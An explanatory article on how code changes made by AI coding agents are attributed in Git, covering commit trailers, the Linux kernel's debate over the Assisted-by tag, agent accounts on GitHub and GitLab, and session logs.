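# Attributing AI agents' code changes: commit trailers, agent accounts, signatures and supply-chain provenance

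## What a Git commit records about who made a change

Code attribution is the practice of recording who wrote, submitted and approved each change to a piece of software. Most software teams keep these records in Git, a version control system that stores successive versions of a set of files. Each stored version is called a commit and includes a name, a date and a short explanation. The files and their history form a repository. Teams usually share a repository through a code host such as GitHub or GitLab, which stores repositories, authenticates accounts and enforces rules about who may change what.

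A commit has a field for an author and a field for a committer. It has none for a program that wrote code on somebody's behalf, and such programs are now common. A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read a repository, edit files, run commands and often make commits of its own. Earlier AI assistants completed lines inside an editor, and Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, consider it "essentially impossible" to find out from a repository whether a developer used one. Agents leave more behind, such as names in commits, characteristic branch names and accounts of their own. How far anyone can trust these traces depends on who wrote them and who could have altered them. It also depends on the question, and four questions tend to run together:

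- Which lines did an agent write?
- Which agent wrote them?
- Whose account acted?
- On whose instruction or decision did the change happen?

In this invented example, several parties contribute to one change. Maya, a developer, asks a coding agent to fix a bug in how a program parses dates. The agent writes 40 lines and commits them. Maya rewrites 5 of those lines and commits again. Tom's account approves the change, Maya merges it as a single combined commit, and a build service turns the result into a package that other people install.

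Because the case is invented, we know the true answers. The agent wrote 35 of the 40 lines that reach users. It combined a particular model with a particular harness, the software around the model that runs its tools. Maya gave the instruction and decided to keep the 35 lines, and her account submitted and merged the change. Tom's account approved it, but his own part is less certain even here, because an approval shows only that a person or program used his account.

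### The commit object

This is the agent's first commit as Git might store it, except that the hashes are shortened. The notes on the right are not part of the commit.

```
tree 7be0c4...                                       snapshot of all files
parent a41f92...                                     the previous commit
author Maya <maya@example.com> 1780000000 +0200      who wrote the change
committer Maya <maya@example.com> 1780000000 +0200   who made the commit

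Fix parsing of two-digit years                       message: subject

Dates such as 03/04/26 came out a century early.     message: body

Assisted-by: ExampleAgent 2.1                        message: trailer
```

The long numbers are times in seconds since the start of 1970, each followed by a time zone. Here they give the date 28 May 2026. A first commit has no parent, and a commit that joins lines of work has two or more. Everything below the blank line is the message, which is free text.

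The tree line points to a snapshot of every file, not to the difference from the previous version. When somebody asks what a commit changed, Git works out the difference by comparing the commit's snapshot with its parent's. A commit therefore records nothing about individual lines, and the names in it apply to the whole difference. In Maya's case, comparing the two commits would separate her 5 lines from the agent's 35. If she had corrected the agent's work before the first commit, there would be only one snapshot, and comparing it with its parent's would show 40 new lines with nothing to distinguish hers from the agent's.

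Git identifies each commit by a hash, a string of characters computed from the commit's contents. According to Git's handbook, *Pro Git*, Git puts the object's type, a space, the length of the contents and a null byte in front of the contents, then runs the result through the SHA-1 function, which returns 40 hexadecimal characters. Changing one letter of Maya's name would produce a different hash. Each commit also contains its parent's hash, so changing an old commit alters the hash of every commit after it, and anyone with a copy of the original history can detect the substitution. Even the command for "amending" a commit creates a new one and leaves the old one unchanged.

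All this protects the contents against later alteration, but it doesn't show that they were true to begin with, because Git hashes a commit with a false author in the same way. The handbook's chapter *Signing Your Work* says Git is "cryptographically secure, but it's not foolproof", and then covers digital signatures, which tie a commit to a cryptographic key.

A valid hash also doesn't show that a commit belongs to the project under whose address it appears. ramimac.me's *GitHub Commit Autopsy* examines a commit that GitHub displays under `actions/checkout`, a widely used GitHub project, with the name and picture of Guillermo Rauch, the chief executive of the software company Vercel. An impostor made the commit in a fork (a copy of the repository under another account), and the project never merged it. It appears under `actions/checkout` because GitHub lets a fork's commits be opened under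 the original project's address.

### Author and committer

*Viewing the Commit History*, another chapter of *Pro Git*, defines the author as "the person who originally wrote the work" and the committer as the person who last applied it. The distinction comes from projects where a contributor sends in a change and a core member adds it to the repository, and it gives both people credit. The two fields usually hold the same name.

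Git takes the name and email address in a commit from two settings on the computer where the commit is made, `user.name` and `user.email`. The user can set these, and the commit's dates, to anything. Code hosts can then make this information look more reliable than it is. GitHub compares the email address in the commit with those of its registered accounts and, if it finds a match, links the commit to that account's profile without requiring a login. According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting commits*, this link doesn't give the account's owner access to the repository.

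The author and committer fields are easy to forge. In *Attributing Open-Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult*, Holtgrave, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) describe how one of them pushed a commit under the email address of Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating dependencies. GitHub displayed it just like a genuine Dependabot commit. The group also compared the two fields with the pusher, the account that GitHub authenticated when it received the commit. Among 437,211 commits to 7,546 repositories between April and July 2024, author, committer and pusher were the same account in only 30.1%. Mismatches are too common to be a sign of an agent or an impostor, and most need not be suspicious, because code review, bots and mirrored repositories all separate the roles. JetBrains, for instance, has a bot that commits and pushes work by its human developers.

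Anyone can make a commit under an AI agent's name as easily as under a person's. *IronWorm* (2026), an analysis of self-spreading malware from the software security company JFrog, describes commits that the malware made under the author name "claude", which is also the name of Anthropic's AI model. A count of agent commits based on author name alone would have included them. The malware also gave its commits false dates. One appeared to be about 13 years old, although the malware had pushed them all within the previous few days, using a developer's stolen credentials.

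### Trailers

The last line of Maya's example commit is a trailer, a line of the form "Key: value" at the end of a commit message. Programmers have long used trailers to record facts that Git has no field for, such as `Reviewed-by` for a reviewer or `Co-authored-by` for a second author. `Assisted-by` names a tool.

Git trailers must form a group at the end of the commit message, with a blank line before it. Either every line in the group must be a trailer, or at least a quarter of the lines must be trailers and one of them must have a key that Git generates or the user has configured. The key may not contain spaces, and a colon normally separates it from the value. A long value can continue on further lines if each begins with a space or tab. If Maya adds a closing paragraph below the `Assisted-by` line, Git no longer reads that line as a trailer, although a plain text search still finds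 it.

Git does not check any of the values. Its `interpret-trailers` command can add a trailer, replace one or skip adding it if the key is already there, and a hook (a script that Git runs automatically at commit time) can do the same for every commit. An agent, its harness, a hook or Maya could have written the line in the example, and the stored text would be the same.

### How an agent comes to commit

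Many developers let an agent edit files and then commit the result by hand, so Git receives only the changed files from the agent. Robbes and colleagues found that some agents that do commit have a special tool for it, but more commonly they run Git through the command line they also use for compiling and testing. Agents often write the commit message too. On Maya's machine, the agent's Git command uses her settings unless something overrides them, which is why the example commit names her as both author and committer even though it contains 40 lines she did not write. An agent may add its own name as co-author or, less commonly, as author, or it may leave its name out.

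Other agents work on a remote service. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the agent has its own temporary environment, which runs on GitHub's automation system, GitHub Actions. Visual Studio Code's *Explore Agentic Development* explains that the agent opens a pull request with an empty first commit, then pushes more commits as it works, even if the developer has closed the editor. The settings on the developer's computer don't affect these commits.

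Microsoft's *Understanding and enabling the GitHub Copilot Cloud Agent* contrasts an agent in an editor, whose session is private, with the cloud agent, whose work colleagues can see afterwards in commits and session logs. (A session is one run of an agent, from first instruction to end.) A commit by itself contains neither the session nor the prompt. Robbes and colleagues note one common case where the prompt stays public: a developer assigns an issue, a ticket on the code host, to an agent, and the text of the issue is the prompt. They also found it hard to tell from commits how closely a developer had supervised the agent or whether the developer had edited the code.

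### Branches, pull requests and merges

A branch is a name that points to a commit and moves forward with each new commit. The agent and Maya would normally work on a side branch and leave the main branch unchanged until the fix is ready. Maya then opens a pull request (called a merge request on GitLab), which is a proposal on the code host to bring the side branch's commits into the main branch. Other people can read the changes, comment on them, and submit a review that approves the pull request or asks for changes.

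A repository's owners can protect a branch so that the code host refuses updates that do not meet conditions such as an approving review or a passing test run. SLSA's *Source* requirements, part of a specification for software supply-chain security, use the main branch and release branches as examples of what an organisation might protect, and leave experimental branches open. The code host keeps protection rules and reviews outside the commit, so a copy of the repository does not by itself include Tom's approval. Even on the host, the label "merged" does not prove that a pull request satisfied the protection rules. GitHub's *Pull request merges* explains that if a pull request's commits reach the main branch another way, such as through a second pull request, GitHub marks the first as merged whether or not it satisfied those rules.

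Anyone with write permission can merge Maya's branch in up to three ways, depending on the repository's settings. These methods have very different effects on the branch's two commits.

| Merge type on GitHub | What the main branch receives | Names and hashes |
|---|---|---|
| Merge commit | Both original commits, plus one that joins the branches | Originals unchanged |
| Rebase merge | A new copy of each commit, without a joining commit | Author stays, committer and hash change |
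| Squash merge | One new commit with the combined change | New commit, new message, new hash |

A merge commit and a rebase merge both keep the agent's 40 lines separate from Maya's 5 corrections. But a rebase merge gives the commits new hashes, so a record that identified the agent's commit by its old hash no longer matches any commit on the main branch. Rebase merging also drops commits that were empty from the start, which would include a cloud agent's opening commit.

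Squash merging removes the boundary between commits. According to GitHub's documentation, a disadvantage is that it loses information about when specific changes were made and who authored the original commits. GitHub used to credit only the person who opened the pull request. Since the change described in GitHub's *Improved attribution when squashing commits* (2019), it has credited every commit author in the pull request as a co-author. This helps when two people, or a person and an agent with its own author name, both made commits. It doesn't help with Maya's branch, because both commits list Maya as the author.

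Whether the new commit keeps the `Assisted-by` line depends on its message. For a pull request with several commits, the default message is the pull request's title and a list of the commits, according to GitHub's *Configuring commit squashing for pull requests*. A repository's administrators can choose the title alone, the title with commit details, or the title with the pull request's description. With the title alone, the default message omits the agent's trailer. With commit details, the message may include the trailer, but possibly in the middle, where Git does not read it as a trailer. Whoever merges can also edit the message before confirming, so Maya could delete or restore the line without changing the code.

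The build service then builds the package from the squashed commit. It may issue an attestation, a signed statement about how it built the package, which can identify the commit by its hash. A user who looks up that hash finds one 40-line change under Maya's name, perhaps with a mention of the agent. The pull request's page may still show the two original commits. In an ordinary copy of the repository, Git may delete them once no branch, tag or local log leads to them.

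## Commit trailers that name an AI agent

Software projects mention AI in commits mainly through two trailers. `Co-authored-by` lists an agent as a co-author alongside the human, while `Assisted-by` lists it as a tool. A third trailer, `Signed-off-by`, predates coding agents and records a person's promise that they have the right to submit the code. Git doesn't verify any of these trailers, so their value depends on how they were added and who had a reason to leave them out.

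### How the line gets there

When Maya's agent commits its 40 lines, the model first writes a commit message. The harness passes the message to Git, usually as part of a `git commit` command. Git runs any hooks on Maya's machine, then stores the message and computes the hash. A trailer can be added at any point before Git computes the hash.

The simplest method is to tell the model to write the trailer. Many agents read standing instructions from a file in the repository, often named `AGENTS.md`. In a message to the Linux kernel's developers, Konstantin Ryabitsev (2026) described using such instructions to have an agent write `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`. The words in brackets show reviewers what the large language model (LLM) was used for. The model reports this itself, and it can miss the instruction or list `tests` when a person wrote them.

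A hook is more regular, because it runs whether or not the model follows instructions. Git's `prepare-commit-msg` hook receives the name of the file that holds the message and can edit that file before the commit exists. This invented hook adds a trailer whenever the harness has set a variable called `AGENT_SESSION`:

```
#!/bin/sh
if [ -n "$AGENT_SESSION" ]; then
  git interpret-trailers --in-place \
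    --if-exists addIfDifferent \
    --trailer "Assisted-by: ExampleAgent 2.1" "$1"
fi
```

The hook detects where the commit command ran, not who wrote the code. If the agent edits the files and Maya commits them from her own terminal, the variable isn't set, so the hook doesn't add the trailer. If Maya writes the code and asks the agent to commit it, the hook adds the trailer to her work. Git also doesn't copy hooks when someone clones a repository, so each contributor has to install them.

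Most developers write neither hooks nor instructions, so the tool's maker decides how their commits credit the agent. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code ended its commit messages with a `Co-Authored-By` line for Claude by default. The line came from Anthropic's instructions to the model, and users could change it, or remove it with an empty value, in the `attribution` setting. OpenAI's Codex had a similar setting, `commit_attribution`. The command-line agent from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, credited Cursor unless the user switched off `attributeCommitsToAgent`. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent was unusual in naming both the agent and the requester, and it reversed the usual roles by listing Copilot as the commit's author and the person who assigned the task as co-author.

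These switches make a missing trailer ambiguous. A commit without one may contain no AI work, or it may come from a developer who changed a setting and forgot about it.

### The dispute over Copilot's co-author line

A default setting can also put an agent's name on work it had no part in. In March 2026, version 1.110 of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, added a setting called `git.addAICoAuthor`. According to It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot*, the setting was meant to add `Co-authored-by: Copilot` to commits that involved AI-generated code, and it was off by default. In April a Microsoft product manager submitted a pull request that turned it on by default. Developers then found the line on commits they had written without Copilot, even with Copilot disabled, and Microsoft reversed the change.

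Microsoft had started adding text to people's commits without asking them, which would have annoyed some users even if every line had been accurate. Some lines were also false, because VS Code's feature misjudged whether the changes included any from AI. An agent that writes its own commit message has at least taken part in making the commit, but a code editor has to work out whether any of the uncommitted changes came from AI, perhaps hours after somebody typed or accepted them.

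A false trailer can harm a contributor. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, writes that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted AI contributions, but gives no count. In any project with such a rule, a false `Co-authored-by: Copilot` could get a hand-written patch rejected. The contributor would then have to prove that no AI was involved, which nothing in the repository could show.

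### Signed-off-by and the kernel's first rule

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have argued about these lines, and their arguments are unusually well documented. Contributors email patches, or proposed changes, to public mailing lists. Maintainers, who each look after a part of the kernel, apply the patches to their own repositories and pass them up to Linus Torvalds, who started the project. A patch needs a `Signed-off-by` line from its submitter, and each maintainer who handles it adds another.

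A person who adds a `Signed-off-by` line to a commit certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short statement from 2004. The signer confirms one of three things: that they wrote the contribution and may submit it under the project's licence, that it builds on earlier work whose licence allows this, or that they received it unchanged from someone who certified the same. They also accept that the contribution and the sign-off will stay on public record. Despite its name, the line is not a cryptographic signature.

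The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding `Signed-off-by` because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it meets the licensing requirements, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution.

Git doesn't enforce this rule. `git commit -s` adds a sign-off using the same name and email settings as the author field, so if Maya's agent ran it, the result would be identical to a sign-off that Maya added after studying every line. The rule still has a practical effect, because a person whose name is on a patch can't answer a complaint about it by saying that the agent vouched for the code.

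`Assisted-by` was instead meant to disclose that a tool had taken part. In November 2025, while developers were drafting general guidelines for tool-generated content, Torvalds (2025) argued against treating AI as special. Kernel developers had long used programs such as Coccinelle to make mechanical changes across many files. Torvalds wanted contributors to say when any tool had helped with a patch and explain how they had used it.

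The AI document followed from the 2025 Maintainers Summit, an annual meeting of about 30 kernel developers. Sasha Levin, in *docs: add AI Coding Assistants documentation*, wrote it partly for the assistants themselves, with a pointer in the kernel's README file so that they would find the instructions. The required line had this format:

```
Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
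```

Contributors could list specialised analysis tools at the end, but not compilers, editors or Git. Many contributors never saw the rule, so in *docs: add an Assisted-by mention to submitting-patches.rst*, Jonathan Corbet added a short notice to the kernel's main guide for submitters, hoping a few more would see it.

### From model names to "LLM"

The objections peaked in July 2026, when Christian Brauner (2026) complained in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* that the kernel's history had begun to work like "a free advertising platform" for AI companies. Brauner saw no use for the model names and thought the whole requirement pointless because few people outside the core contributors followed it. As a compromise, the patch replaced the agent and model with one word, making the trailer `Assisted-by: LLM`.

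Jeff Layton's patch *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* went further the next day. Layton agreed about the advertising and the poor compliance, and saw no point in collecting flawed data for an unclear purpose.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, used the tag to decide how to review a patch and didn't care which name it contained. Laurent Pinchart used the same information to decide how much priority to give a patch, but didn't need a tag for that, only a readable statement included with the submission.

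If the trailer is meant to help review, the model's name adds little, and requiring it caused other problems. Theodore Ts'o, in a message quoted in Mauro Carvalho Chehab's reply, pointed out that some developers might be using unreleased products whose names were not public. Kroah-Hartman knew of companies that refused to let the name appear, and of people who might like to show off which model they used.

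The advertising complaint has some force, since naming a product throughout a large public commit history can promote it. But the shorter line, `Assisted-by: LLM`, omits information that might matter later. If a particular model turned out to introduce the same subtle mistake repeatedly, developers could search for its name and recheck only those commits, whereas with the shorter line they would have to recheck every commit with that trailer.

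The shorter tag also didn't show how much the model had done. David Hildenbrand told the list that without a tag he couldn't tell whether or how a contributor had used an LLM, and that even with one he still couldn't tell how. A contributor could add the same line after asking a model to find a typo or to write a driver. Ryabitsev's bracketed list of tasks was one way to address this, but he did not ask for it to become part of the rule.

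On 22 July Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recirculated Brauner's patch and asked whether there was a consensus behind it. He also reported that at least one maintainer was removing `Assisted-by` lines from patches before applying them, and asked whether the shorter form would end the practice. A contributor whose patches go through such a maintainer could follow the rule and still end up with a commit that lacks the trailer. The commit would show no sign of the removal, so only somebody who compared it with the original email would notice.

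The kernel adopted the shorter form, and by early September its documentation asked for `Assisted-by: LLM`.

### Why the kernel dropped the tag

The new wording lasted only a few months. On 8 October 2026 the Maintainers Summit in Prague agreed to drop the tag, and Levin posted a patch the next day to remove it from the documentation. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports the figures behind the decision. Only 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in the development of version 7.3 had the tag, or about 10%. One maintainer, Dave Airlie, guessed that roughly 90% of contributors were using LLMs. His guess was about people rather than patches, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable, but nobody at the meeting seems to have thought that 10% was close to the truth.

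Compliance had been rising. In July, Corbet counted 706 tagged commits, about 5% of commits, in the first test release of version 7.2. He said then that the project should either get serious about enforcing the rule or drop it, and he repeated this in Prague.

When tags are used this rarely, a reviewer learns little from a missing one. Suppose that half of all patches involved an LLM, that 10% have the tag, and that every tag is correct. Finding a tag then confirms that an LLM was involved. But of every 100 patches, 90 have no tag, and 40 of those involved an LLM, so finding no tag only lowers the reviewer's estimate of the chance of LLM involvement from 50% to 44%.

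One participant in the July discussion thought the kernel could not have enforced the rule, because a contributor can deny using an LLM and even a patch with many signs of it offers no definite proof. Disclosure then penalises honest contributors. This was a practical concern, since Pinchart used the information to set priorities. At the summit, according to Linux Stans, Arnd Bergmann said that a reverse tag, `Not-assisted-by`, would help him decide whom to spend time helping. Thomas Gleixner had suggested the tag half as a joke. Torvalds thought many people were ashamed to admit using the tools, and he feared that a compulsory tag might scare them off.

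Kroah-Hartman had replied in July that he could ask a contributor directly, and "if they lie, well, that's on them". This is a fair defence of disclosure as a duty between people, because lying to a maintainer damages a working relationship and a written rule makes the lie clearer. But the rule doesn't make the tag a dependable record for anybody who reads the history later. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that by October Kroah-Hartman supported the removal too. Shuah Khan, who still found the tag useful, was in the minority.

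Pinchart argued that the kernel still needed to set clear expectations, even if some people would ignore them. Torvalds replied sarcastically that perhaps developers should also give up compilers and write assembly code, to show that they understood their programs. He expected people to understand what they submit, whichever tools they use. His comparison is a good argument against banning AI but a weaker one against asking for disclosure, because a reviewer who knows that a patch came from a model can look for the mistakes that models tend to make. Torvalds himself had asked for explanations of tool use a year earlier.

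The kernel's separate guidelines on generated content stayed in force, so Slashdot's headline, *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), overstates the change. As someone had pointed out in July in a reply to Layton's patch, those guidelines ask contributors to disclose their use of code-generation tools. Participants at the summit also suggested a new place for this information, the cover letter, which is an email that introduces a series of patches. Contributors can use it to explain in a few sentences what the model did and what they checked themselves.

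Torvalds gave an example of such an explanation that same month, when he posted ten patches to speed up simultaneous reads of one file. According to Slashdot's summary of the coverage, he said Claude Code had written the implementation, the tests and the first documentation, and had reviewed the code under his direction, while he ran the benchmarks himself. A one-line tag could not have held this much detail. Reviewers later found a race condition, an error that depends on the timing of events.

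The current Linux kernel documentation no longer has a section on attribution, but it still bans sign-offs by agents and lists the human submitter's responsibilities. An agent that finds and fixes a bug may write a detailed commit message, but it must leave the result for a person to review and must never send anything itself.

### Credit, copyright and responsibility

Apache, a foundation that supports several hundred open-source projects, has taken a looser approach. Its draft guide, *"Authored by" and "Co-authored" tags*, is not official policy, and nothing in it is compulsory. The guide recommends naming as author the person who made the important creative choices, even where an AI tool drafted some of the code. Its list of best practices reserves `Co-authored-by` for people, but elsewhere it accepts `Co-authored-by: Claude` as "a provenance record rather than a legal assertion". It also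 describes a proposed trailer, `ai-assisted-by`, which would avoid this ambiguity, and suggests an `Apache-ai` tag where AI played a significant role. The foundation's official guidance from 2023 recommended a different trailer, `Generated-by`.

The draft's caution about `Co-authored-by` is justified. Programmers use that trailer to share credit, which a person, unlike a model, can put on a CV or use to earn a project's trust. When a code host lists an agent among a project's contributors, this mostly benefits the company that sells the agent. However, GitHub recognises and displays `Co-authored-by`, while it treats `Assisted-by` as ordinary text. Projects must therefore choose between a visible trailer with a misleading name and an accurate one that few readers will see.

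"Author" also has a legal meaning. The draft cites *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a 2025 decision in which a US appeals court held that a machine could not be the author of a copyrighted work. The applicant had listed a machine as the sole author, so the court did not have to decide how much a person must contribute when using one. A `Co-authored-by: Claude` trailer doesn't determine that either, or give the model any rights, and generated code doesn't become human writing if the trailer is omitted.

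Critics of the kernel's decision see a greater legal danger in having no record. LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) cites US Copyright Office guidance that people registering a partly AI-generated work should claim only the human parts. The post argues that if nobody can tell which parts of Linux humans wrote, nobody can claim copyright in it in the US. Nobody could then enforce the kernel's licence, the GPL, which obliges companies that distribute modified versions to share their source code.

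This conclusion is too strong. The kernel contains decades of code written before coding agents existed, and by the post's own account the courts have not settled the law. The tag also didn't record which lines an agent wrote, which the argument requires. In Maya's example, one `Assisted-by` line on a squashed commit would cover all 40 lines, including the 5 she wrote. But the critics have a point that the kernel project gave up useful information. A tag on 10% of commits would have shown a lawyer, or an engineer looking for defects, where to start.

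The kernel project requires a human to sign off on each patch and take responsibility for it. That works well for deciding whom to contact when a patch breaks something, but it was never meant to show how the patch was written. Maya's sign-off is the same whether she wrote every line, corrected 5 of 40, or approved the agent's work without reading it.

### How merges lose trailers

Even an accurate trailer may not reach the main branch intact. If Maya squash-merges on GitHub and the default message includes commit details, it looks roughly like this:

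```
Fix date parsing (#214)

* Fix parsing of two-digit years

Dates such as 03/04/26 came out a century early.

Assisted-by: ExampleAgent 2.1

* Leave four-digit years unchanged
```

The `Assisted-by` line is now in the middle of the message, so Git doesn't parse it as a trailer, and programs that rely on Git's trailer parsing won't find it. If the agent had made the last commit instead of the first, the line would have come at the end and Git would have parsed it, even though the agent's contribution would have been the same.

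Squashing on a developer's own computer has similar results. `git merge --squash` indents the original commit messages in the new message it prepares, so their trailers no longer start at the beginning of a line. In an interactive rebase, which lets a developer rearrange and combine commits, the `fixup` option merges a commit into the previous one and discards the later commit's message. A developer who combines commits this way may remove an agent's trailer without having seen it.

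A hook like the one above would not help with GitHub's squash merge, because GitHub creates the new commit on its own servers and Maya's hooks run only on her machine. She would have to move the trailer to the end of the message by hand.

The kernel's email process loses different information. When a maintainer applies a patch with `git am`, the commit keeps the patch's message, including its trailers. Git leaves out any notes the contributor wrote below a line of three dashes, and the cover letter is a separate email that never becomes part of the commit. Moving disclosure to the cover letter gives reviewers a fuller account but leaves it out of the repository. The public mailing-list archive still has the letter, but a developer who traces a bug to a commit years later has to find the right email there.

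## Accounts for agents and links to their sessions

A trailer is only text in a commit message, but code hosts also record which account pushed a commit or opened a pull request. An agent appears in those records only if it has its own account. Work it does through a developer's account is recorded as the developer's.

### Working through a developer's account

When Maya's agent runs Git in her terminal, it uses the name and email address in her Git settings. It also uses her login for the code host, usually a key or an access token, which the host checks when it receives a push. The host's record is therefore the same as if she had typed the commands herself.

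A developer can change the name on a commit without changing the login used to push it. In *Agent Identity for Git Commits*, Poehnelt does this with environment variables, because they override Git's settings for a single command without changing the developer's configuration. The commit then names a bot, but if the agent pushes with Maya's key, the code host still authenticates Maya. A commit can also carry Maya's name but be pushed with a bot's token. A copy of the repository contains only the names, so these cases can be told apart only on the host.

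An agent with Maya's login also has her permissions. It can reach every repository that her key or token can reach, and a token with enough permissions would let it merge or approve pull requests in her name. To cut off the agent, she has to replace her own credentials.

This arrangement seems to be common. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identity. The rest run them on shared keys (45.6%) or on credentials inherited from people. These figures cover business agents of all kinds, so the share for coding agents could be quite different. Shared keys are worse for attribution than inherited credentials, because with a shared key the host's record doesn't even narrow the work down to one person.

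### Creating an account for an agent

Cognition's *GitHub Enterprise Server*, a setup guide for the coding agent Devin, describes two ways to give an agent its own access. The simpler way is to set up a service account, an ordinary user account that a program uses, and give it a personal access token. The token works like a password that only permits certain actions on certain repositories. Any program that has the token can act as the account until it expires or somebody revokes it.

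The other way is a GitHub App, which an administrator registers once and then installs on each organisation where the agent should work. The app has a private key instead of a password. It signs a request with the key, and GitHub returns a token that lasts an hour and covers only the repositories and permissions of that installation. Pull requests and comments made with this token appear under the app's name, followed by `[bot]`.

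Both methods separate the agent's permissions from Maya's, and an administrator can remove the agent without affecting her. But the account usually belongs to a product. Every customer's Devin may work under the same bot name, so the name doesn't identify a particular run or the person who started it.

### Copilot's commits and session links

GitHub's Copilot coding agent, now called Copilot cloud agent, has its own account with narrow permissions. According to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, it can push only to branches whose names begin with `copilot/`, and it ignores comments from people without write permission. It also can't access repositories other than the one it is working in, according to Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com*.

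Copilot's commits name it as author and the requester as co-author, and since 20 March 2026 they have also included a link to the log of the session, which GitHub announced in *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*. If Maya had given her date bug to Copilot, the result might have looked like this:

```
author Copilot

Fix parsing of two-digit years

Agent-Logs-Url: <address of the session log>
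Co-authored-by: Maya <maya@example.com>
```

This commit names the agent and the requester and links to the log of their session, which is far more than most commits offer. An impostor could use Copilot's name and paste in a link from an unrelated session. But according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026), Copilot has signed its commits since April 2026, and an impostor's commit would lack that signature. A careful reader would also open the log and check that it covers the change.

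The session log shows the agent's reasoning and the tools it used to study the repository, make changes and test them. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* says that anyone with access to the repository can see a cloud session. Taken literally, that includes every reader of a public repository. Users can archive these sessions but can't delete them. A Microsoft blog post by jorgebalderas, *Demystifying GitHub Copilot Security Controls* (2025), says they are kept for the life of the account.

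GitHub calls the trailer a "permanent link", which is accurate as long as the account exists and the project stays on GitHub. The log is stored on GitHub's servers rather than in the repository, so if the project moved to another host, its commits would keep the link, but readers without access to the old repository couldn't open it.

Companies on GitHub's enterprise plan also have an audit log, which nobody can change by rewriting a commit. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* lists its main fields. `actor_is_agent` marks the event as an agent's, `user` names the person who initiated it, and `agent_session_id` identifies the session if there was one. The log goes back only 180 days, so GitHub recommends copying it to a separate system to keep a longer history. It also omits prompts that developers send to Copilot from their own machines.

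Since July 2026 some enterprises have been able to collect the local prompts as well. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) describes a feed of prompts, responses and tool calls from the cloud agent, the command line and several code editors. Each record has a user, a time and the text of the exchange, which GitHub cuts off if the record would exceed one megabyte. The records have no field for a repository or commit hash, so an investigator who starts from a suspicious commit would have to search the text for it.

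For work on a developer's own machine, the link tends to run from the session to the commit. Visual Studio Code can keep a local database of Copilot sessions, and according to Microsoft's *Query session history with chronicle*, VS Code extracts commit hashes from the agent's terminal commands and tool calls. Maya could use the database to find the session behind one of her commits, but a colleague with only the commit couldn't, because local sessions are private unless she shares them, and she can delete them. The database keeps only the first 1,000 characters of each message she wrote, so even she would find a longer instruction incomplete.

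### Devin, Jules, Cursor and Claude

Other cloud agents differ in where they put the names, and some let the user choose. Google's coding agent, Jules, was the sole author of its commits until Google added two more options, described in *Auto-Fixing CI Failures and configure Jules to commit as you* (2026). Cursor's cloud agent follows the same pattern as Copilot, as an employee explained in the company forum thread *Commit attribution opt-out ignored*.

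| Agent and setting | Commit author | Co-author |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent | Copilot | Person who gave the task |
| Cursor cloud agent | Cursor Agent | The user |
| Jules, default | Jules | None |
| Jules, co-authored | Jules or the user | The other one |
| Jules, user only | The user | None |

Google made the change so that work people started through Jules would count towards their GitHub contribution graphs, which it hadn't before. The co-authored setting gives them credit and keeps the agent's name, while "User only" removes the agent's name. The setting applies to all of a user's repositories and tasks, including scheduled ones. The same update made Jules fix failed tests on its own pull requests without being asked. Under "user only", a commit could therefore name a person who neither wrote it nor knew it was coming.

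The Cursor thread began with a user who had turned attribution off but still found Cursor's name on commits. The employee replied that the setting affects only the agent on the user's computer. Cloud agents have no such setting, but the employee suggested either using a hook to delete lines containing Cursor's address from the commit message, or amending or squashing the commits to change the author. The hook would not change the author field, which isn't part of the message. Amending or squashing does change it, and anyone who can rewrite the branch can do this.

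Cursor also stores the transcripts of cloud sessions. In another thread, *Retention of cloud agent sessions*, a customer wanted to delete them after two weeks or a month because they might contain private customer data. A Cursor employee answered that users could archive sessions but not delete them, and that the company had not yet set explicit retention limits. The customer's worry is reasonable, but deleting a session would prevent an auditor from reading the prompt behind a commit years later.

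Organisations connect Devin to GitHub through a GitHub App, but Cognition also lets individual users link their own GitHub accounts. Devin then opens pull requests from those users' sessions under their names. Within one organisation, GitHub can therefore list a bot as the author of one Devin pull request and a person as the author of another, even if the tasks were identical.

The branch name may still identify the agent. Robbes and colleagues list `devin/`, `jules/`, `cursor/` and `claude/` among the prefixes that agents use. For OpenAI's Codex, their searches of GitHub in October 2025 returned about 2.1 million matches for branches beginning with `codex/`, but only 305 for commits with Codex's email address. Branch names are a weak record, though, because any developer can choose such a name and projects often delete branches after merging them.

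In February, GitHub (2026) released a preview integration that lets a user assign a pull request to Claude or mention `@claude` in a comment, and a "View session" button opens the activity log. When Claude Code runs on a developer's computer, it uses the developer's account and normally adds only a trailer. "Claude" in a project's history may therefore refer to an account that GitHub authenticated or to an unchecked line of text.

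### GitLab's composite identity

For its Duo agents, GitLab tries to record both the agent and the person in the login by issuing a token that belongs to a service account and also contains the ID of the human who started the work. According to GitLab's *Composite identity*, the agent gets the lower of the two accounts' roles on the project. For example, if the human is a Maintainer and the service account is a Developer, the agent gets the Developer role.

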